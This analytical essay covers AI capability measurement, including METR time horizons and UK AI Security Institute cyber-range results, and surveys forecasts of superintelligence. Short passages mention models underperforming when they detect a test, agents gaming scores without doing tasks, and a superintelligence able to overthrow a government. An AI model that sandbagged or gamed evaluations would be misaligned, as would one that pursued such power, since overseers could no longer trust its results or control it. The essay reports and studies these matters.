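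The name "time horizon" misleads many people. The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long a person would take to do the task, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. The agent also can't do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The people METR times are new to each task, so the agent is being compared with a new employee rather than someone who knows the project. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

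GPT-5 came out in August 2025. By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours, and a month later METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR updated its results in November with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

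### How uncertain the horizon is

METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or between three and four doublings. At four months per doubling, METR could not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model more than a year ahead of it on the same trend.

The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In May it added a warning to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

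In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, so the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether they were.

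Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth in horizons therefore came from a range in which longer tasks were only slightly harder.

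### How extrapolation errors grow

If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but since 2023 it has doubled closer to every four months. The choice between these rates makes little difference to a forecast for the next six months but a large difference to longer forecasts.

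| Months ahead | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
| 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold | 5.9 |
| 36 | 35-fold | 512-fold | 14.5 |

If the horizon starts at one 40-hour working week, after two years it reaches about 11 working weeks at the slower rate and 64 at the faster rate. An 11-week project might be one part of a new product, while a 64-week project might be the whole product.

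An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the growth rate, because it doesn't grow over time. If today's horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR thinks, every forecast is 2.3 times too high, but models reach any given horizon only 1.2 doublings late, or about five months if the doubling time is four months. A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is 50 times the present one. Models would reach it in about 23 months if the doubling time is four months and in about 40 months if it is seven.

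Estimates of the rate can change quickly. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks at eight months, which would mean an eightfold rise in two years. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a 34-fold rise over the same period. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. The institute didn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and it warned that its curve is not a forecast.

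Individual forecasters have been wrong in both directions. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his figure of 300 million copies, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed roughly 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, with more than a month of the year left, METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is at about the top of Cotra's range. The year before, by contrast, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was less than a third of that.

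A trend can also end without warning. Many things that grow exponentially at first, such as the number of people with a new disease, later level off in an S-shaped curve. When such a quantity has reached 1 per cent of its final level, it is growing only 1 per cent more slowly than an exponential curve would. METR's data are too noisy to reveal such a small difference, so they don't show whether the ceiling is 100 times the present horizon or 10,000 times, or whether there is a ceiling.

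### Why a test result is a lower bound

If an agent fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing power. A score therefore shows the least a model can do, and somebody else may later get better results from it.

To keep its test results comparable over the years, the AI Security Institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens of reading and writing per task. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, the same model succeeded every time on the sixth as well. In simulations of larger attacks, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that even more would probably have helped.

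Developers also keep training a model while others are testing it. An early version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. Chance could account for some of that difference, but the later version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

A test with only a few attempts can miss an ability. If a model succeeds at a task 26 per cent of the time, it will fail every attempt in about one in 20 tests of ten attempts. So ten failures are not good evidence that a model can't do something, especially if a person misusing it could make hundreds of attempts. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects signs of a test.

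High scores can mislead too. An agent may find a way to get the score without doing the task, so METR's reviewers check for this by hand. A test can also make the task easier than it is in the real world, for instance by leaving out the people who would try to stop an attack. The score is then a lower bound on what the model can do under test conditions, but the model may do less outside them.

### What happens when models solve a test

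A test can't measure the limit of a model's abilities if the model gets everything right. The longest task in the AI Security Institute's set of short cyber tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt. The longest tasks it could handle might therefore have been ones that take an expert 20 hours, or 200.

Faulty test tasks also limit what can be measured. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, and that far fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks could be faulty if the measurement is to work. If mistakes made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98 per cent, and METR would have to report a 99 per cent horizon of zero for every model.

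Scores near the top of a benchmark's scale can also make progress look slower than it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that Mythos was roughly on trend because it scored 93 per cent on a benchmark where the best models had scored about 80 per cent at the start of 2026. But the failure rate fell from about 20 per cent to 7 per cent, so Mythos failed about a third as many problems as the earlier models.

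Testers therefore have to keep building harder tests, and they have to guess how hard to make them.

### The simulated network

Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network that the AI Security Institute has built. The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no deliberate weakness for the models to find, and it followed many of the usual recommendations for protecting a network.

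According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy cyber test. The next two models the institute tested, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 successes in 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably higher.

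The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute knew the recent trend better than almost anyone and had designed the test to stay ahead of it.

The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results still show a large change between models under test, which forecasters had failed to anticipate, but they don't show that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-run company.

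In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its tests make the change look more gradual.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Irregular's easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular's medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular's hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular's elite challenges | None | None |

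The older model could already do some of what the newer one could, but a run on Zero Energy counted as a success only if the model got all the way through. Suppose an attack has 30 necessary steps and a model gets one chance at each. If it succeeds at 90 per cent of steps, it will complete the whole attack about 4 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent it will do so about 74 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry a step, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a moderate improvement could take a model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding.

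Counting the steps a model completes in an attack can give some warning before any model completes the whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on the easier network, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished, according to the AI Security Institute. A count of completed attacks would have shown no progress before April, even though Opus 4.6 was getting halfway on average. But the remaining steps could be much harder, so a model that gets halfway might be one generation from finishing or several.

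Developers can be unsure what a model can do even after they have built it. OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, which it calls Critical, covers models that can break into many well-protected real systems on their own. While preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. The institute later judged that its results supported a Critical rating for both models.

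A solved test can still be useful if testers measure something besides success. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100 per cent on Zero Energy, but the older model typically took 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer one.

### From human-level tests to superintelligence

METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take people, so it can't measure a task that nobody has done. Mathematicians worked on the Jacobian conjecture for 87 years before an AI found a counterexample, but 87 years isn't the length of the task, because nobody knows how much longer people would have needed.

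Even within the human range, very long horizons are hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR therefore thinks that reasonable ways of extending its set of tasks could produce quite different trends. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do whatever one person could do alone in three years, which is much less than a company does in that time.

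A superintelligence would also have to be good at work that a computer can't score. Developers can train a model on programming and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but this is harder when success is slow to appear or difficult to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

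METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If an ability's horizon is 1,000 times shorter than programming's, it is about ten doublings behind. It would reach programming's present level in a little over three years if it doubled every four months, or in nearly six years if it doubled every seven. These estimates assume that it grows as fast as programming has, but an ability that developers don't know how to train might grow much more slowly.

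AI's growing role in AI research could have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

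It is very hard to tell from the data whether the effect compounds. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes either 10 per cent more time or 10 per cent less than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | First three doublings (months) | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 4, 4.4, 4.8 | About 30-fold |
| The same time | 4, 4, 4 | 64-fold |
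| 10% less than the last | 4, 3.6, 3.2 | About 415-fold |

After the first three doublings, the fastest case is less than two and a half months ahead of the slowest. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 was several times larger than that, yet the forecasts for two years ahead differ by a factor of about 14. The fastest case can't continue indefinitely, because the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within 40 months. Something, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take, would have to slow the growth before then, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

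In chess, where the rating scale extends past human ability, programs' ratings rose for decades before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so anyone could extend the trend and estimate roughly when a program would beat the world champion. But chess has a single scale, because people and programs of any strength can play one another. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of that index still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees when tried on the group's own work.

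## What forecasters say about when superintelligence will arrive

Forecasts about advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116. Part of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events.

### Which event the forecast is about

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the answers to that reached 50 per cent only in 2116.

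An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and forecasters should give almost the same date for both. Nothing about AI can explain a gap of 69 years, so at least one of the answers must depend heavily on how the question is worded. Neither question is quite about superintelligence, since a machine could be slightly better than people at everything without being far better.

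In late 2026 most of the debate was about two other milestones. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines them in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without it. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The second is close to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, but the first could be bad at everything except AI research.

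Other definitions also require physical abilities. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus requires a general AI that can, among other things, assemble a model car from written instructions. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might fail that test. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore tells readers to ask "time until what?" He distinguishes the date when a system has some ability, the date when it affects the physical world, and the date when people can no longer change what happens.

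### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The forecasts that predict superintelligence soonest rely on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The version now in dispute is the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI mostly by finding more efficient ways to use the same chips and data.

Whether this process speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AIs do all the research, and each improvement doubles the amount of research they can do. If the next improvement takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, it will take 90 per cent as long, and improvements will come faster and faster. If it takes 2.2 times as much work, it will take 110 per cent as long, and progress will slow down. Nobody has measured this ratio well enough to know whether it is above or below 2.

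*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that growth in AI research effort would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If the century after 1925 had passed at that speed, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow 25-fold each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If AIs were already doing as much research as people, one more year of these trends would increase total research effort about 13-fold.

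But thirteen times the effort may not produce thirteen times as many discoveries, and the paper says that slow or expensive experiments would hold some fields back.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He counts an AI as superintelligent only if it could produce a century of technological progress in a year, given control of laboratories and factories.

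| Stage | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| AGI to AI smarter than the top geniuses in most fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| AGI to a century of progress in a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

Alexander expects the step past human geniuses to be fairly quick because chess and Go programs went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. He is less sure that an AI could make a century of progress in one year. New technology normally comes after many people have tinkered with the previous generation, and if each generation takes more than a year to spread, even a brilliant AI could not progress that fast.

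The sum of his medians, 2044, is not necessarily his median date for superintelligence, because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians of its parts. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year. But the chance that both take one year is only 36 per cent, so the median for the whole project is 11 years rather than two.

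### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of recent years, is a story about a fictional company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence during 2027. Many readers thought Kokotajlo and colleagues expected superintelligence that year. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" for AGI when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

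The most likely year can be well before the median because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take decades. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50 per cent.

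The confusion also affected news reports. When Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that 2027 had been only a "central estimate". A central estimate is normally a median, which 2027 was not. However, Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

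### Surveys and expert panels

A survey's headline date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains the procedure for a group of surveys that includes the 2023 one. Each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst must judge how to fit a smooth curve to each researcher's pairs and how to combine the curves. For example, if three researchers put the chance of an event by 2040 at 90, 30 and 10 per cent, the average is 43 per cent and the median is 30. An analyst who uses averages would therefore report an earlier date in this case than one who uses medians.

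The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the group, which includes computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public. The group also includes superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events.

LEAP's most quoted result is a figure of 23 per cent for "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute added a correction about this figure to *Introducing LEAP* after criticism from the blogger titotal. Respondents had forecast what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to judge it rapid, would answer 23 per cent while giving the rapid scenario almost no chance.

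The experts also disagree widely with one another. The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI will solve one by 2040, or substantially help to solve one, at around 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at around 30 per cent.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected AI to reach the same success rate on tasks of between three and four hours by the end of 2026. These questions are precise enough to score, but a system could meet the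 eight-hour threshold and still be far from superintelligent.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project builds a mathematical model of AI research and updates its forecasts every few months. The forecast dates have at times moved much earlier and at times much later.

| Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year |
| January 2026 | Superintelligence | Closer to 2034 |
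| April 2026 | AI that replaces human programmers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The rows are about different events, so they don't form a single trend, but some of the changes are for the same event. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the model relied on METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo had to guess how long a horizon an AI would need before a company could do without human programmers. He lowered his guess from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

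In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called the uncertainty about this guess a huge weakness and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that the gain in speed doubles at regular intervals, so programmers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI, a gain of 0.5, would later work 2, then 3, then 5 times as fast.

Their forecasts barely changed in August but changed a lot in November, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and his colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. In Kokotajlo's August version of the model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

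In response, Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The median date in the remaining futures was February 2027.

These results support one another less than they seem to. Several of the extrapolations use figures from one company over about a year, so an error in those figures would affect all of them. The February date comes from the small fraction of simulations in which the model had not already failed, and Lifland and his colleagues could not work out why the rest had failed. All their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though somebody might. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey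 in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

### How much AI speeds up research

Cotra explains why a company whose AI progress doubles in speed must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from using more chips for training, so methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips stays on its old trend, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much researcher effort. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, staff reported a factor of 12.

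Tadepalli once accepted similar reasoning but has since changed his mind (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. The figure follows if researchers get in one another's way, so that four times as many people do only twice as much work. Working seven times as fast is then worth having 7², or 49, times as many people.

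OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier model. By the same arithmetic, this is a speed-up of only √(1/0.6), or about 1.3. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the total benefit of AI must be larger. The two figures also come from different companies.

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers many more chips for experiments once AI had made them more productive, and that this explains much of the faster progress. He also points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. Evidence from inside an AI company therefore does little to settle that disagreement.

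### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Christiano

Kokotajlo discussed this disagreement in November 2026 with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that the two agreed on more than he had expected. They differed mainly on the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Kokotajlo put above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20.

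If the chance is the same each year, a yearly chance q gives a total over two years of 1 − (1 − q)². Setting this to 50 per cent gives

q = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 29%,

and setting it to 20 per cent gives

q = 1 − √0.8 ≈ 11%.

Kokotajlo himself thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. In the conversation, Erdil gave a software-only singularity a 10 to 20 per cent chance over three years, or about 3.5 to 7 per cent a year.

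Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. A constant 11 per cent chance each year would reach even odds in about six years, around 2033. He must therefore think that the yearly chance falls after 2028, or that full automation will come well after AI surpasses human experts. His earlier forecasts don't show which, because they were about economic growth. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he gives a median of 2055 to 2060 for the US economy growing by more than 5 per cent a year.

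Kokotajlo and Erdil both think governments need a plan even if the chance is only 20 per cent. They could therefore support some of the same precautions without settling their disagreement.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave a similar warning that month. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. If the chance stayed the same in the second year, the total over two years would be 56 per cent, about as high as Kokotajlo's figure.

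Other people revised their views too. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), in the defence publication Defense One, reported that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. Mowshowitz also thinks many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already been describing how fast they were moving. Most of the revisions followed the same METR report, so they are not independent evidence.

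### Track records

The oldest forecasts were much too early. In 1965, I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) also lists a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which instead took 39. Because the archive includes only failed predictions, it can't be used to estimate how often forecasters are wrong. Open Philanthropy concluded in a 2016 review of the field's history that some of the earliest researchers, though not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades.

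More recently, Fortune's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024) reported a forecast whose deadline passed in 2025. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that Musk had also promised fully autonomous cars within about a year almost every year since 2015.

Researchers as a group have done better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an earlier round of the expert survey with what happened. Six milestones came earlier than the researchers had expected and six came later, mostly by small margins. If median forecasts are good, about half of the events should come before the predicted dates.

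Since 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

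The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made similar mistakes. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53 per cent before 2026 began. The panel also forecast a three-hour horizon by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April, while the survey was still open.

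Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI company leaders were the only group who were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that things the leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Superforecasters also estimated the pace of AI in 2022 for the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A reply under *The case for AGI by 2030* gives those estimates little weight because they predate ChatGPT, include very inaccurate forecasts of computing power, and came from people who had been good at forecasting near-term politics, which may not help with forecasting AI over decades. By spring 2026, however, the institute's superforecasters expected faster progress than its experts did.

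*AI 2027* has held up fairly well, even though it was one of the most aggressive forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the leading company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

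### The mathematical results of 2026

Almost nobody foresaw how soon AI would solve major open mathematical problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations that describe how fluids flow. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, who had found the Jacobian counterexample together, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

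Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had assumed a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

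One correct forecast doesn't show that Schmidt had a better method, because with enough forecasters somebody will be right by luck. The researchers' mistake is more informative, because their forecast was the median of a large group and was wrong by 28 years. That is a good reason to distrust similar surveys that give a date in the 2040s. But the researchers could be just as wrong in the other direction about a different event, such as when robots will be able to repair old plumbing.

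### What near-term accuracy shows about superintelligence

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was small enough to be chance. So far, then, forecasters' records on recent test scores give no reason to put more trust in the earlier dates for superintelligence.

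AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks, and that their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that 2030 is about right. Lifland and Erdil could agree on every test score for 2025 and still disagree by decades about superintelligence, because they disagree about what high scores lead to. If both predicted the same scores equally well, those scores would not be evidence for one view over the other.

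Even waiting for the event itself separates the two views slowly. Suppose someone starts out undecided between a yearly chance of 29 per cent and one of 11 per cent. If no superintelligence arrives in 2027, the first view predicted this with a probability of 71 per cent and the second with 89, so the person should now give the first view

0.71/(0.71 + 0.89) ≈ 44%.

A second uneventful year would lower this only to about 38 per cent, so a forecaster with short timelines could be wrong two years in a row without having made an unreasonable forecast. Learning sooner which side is right requires predictions on which the two sides differ. According to Patel, Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the platform Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

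### When it arrives and what it could do

Most of the forecasters' milestones involve tasks people already do, such as AI research or office work. So even a perfect forecast of when AI will surpass people at all of these tasks would be little help in predicting what it could do that people can't.

Some forecasts combine when a superintelligence will arrive with what it will be able to do. Christiano's one in three is the chance that a superintelligence will arrive within a year and be able to overthrow the government. If someone thinks a new superintelligence would have a 70 per cent chance of being that powerful, the one in three implies a 48 per cent chance that it arrives. Someone else could accept the 48 per cent but give it only a 10 per cent chance of being that powerful, which would make the combined chance about 5 per cent.

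Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, doubts that a new system would have great effects immediately. In the Irish Examiner article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Castagna says that having a superintelligent computer for military work doesn't mean anyone can fit it into strategic documents written over the past 20 years. This is a good reason to expect armies to adopt such a system slowly, but it is less reassuring about an AI that acts without waiting to be adopted.
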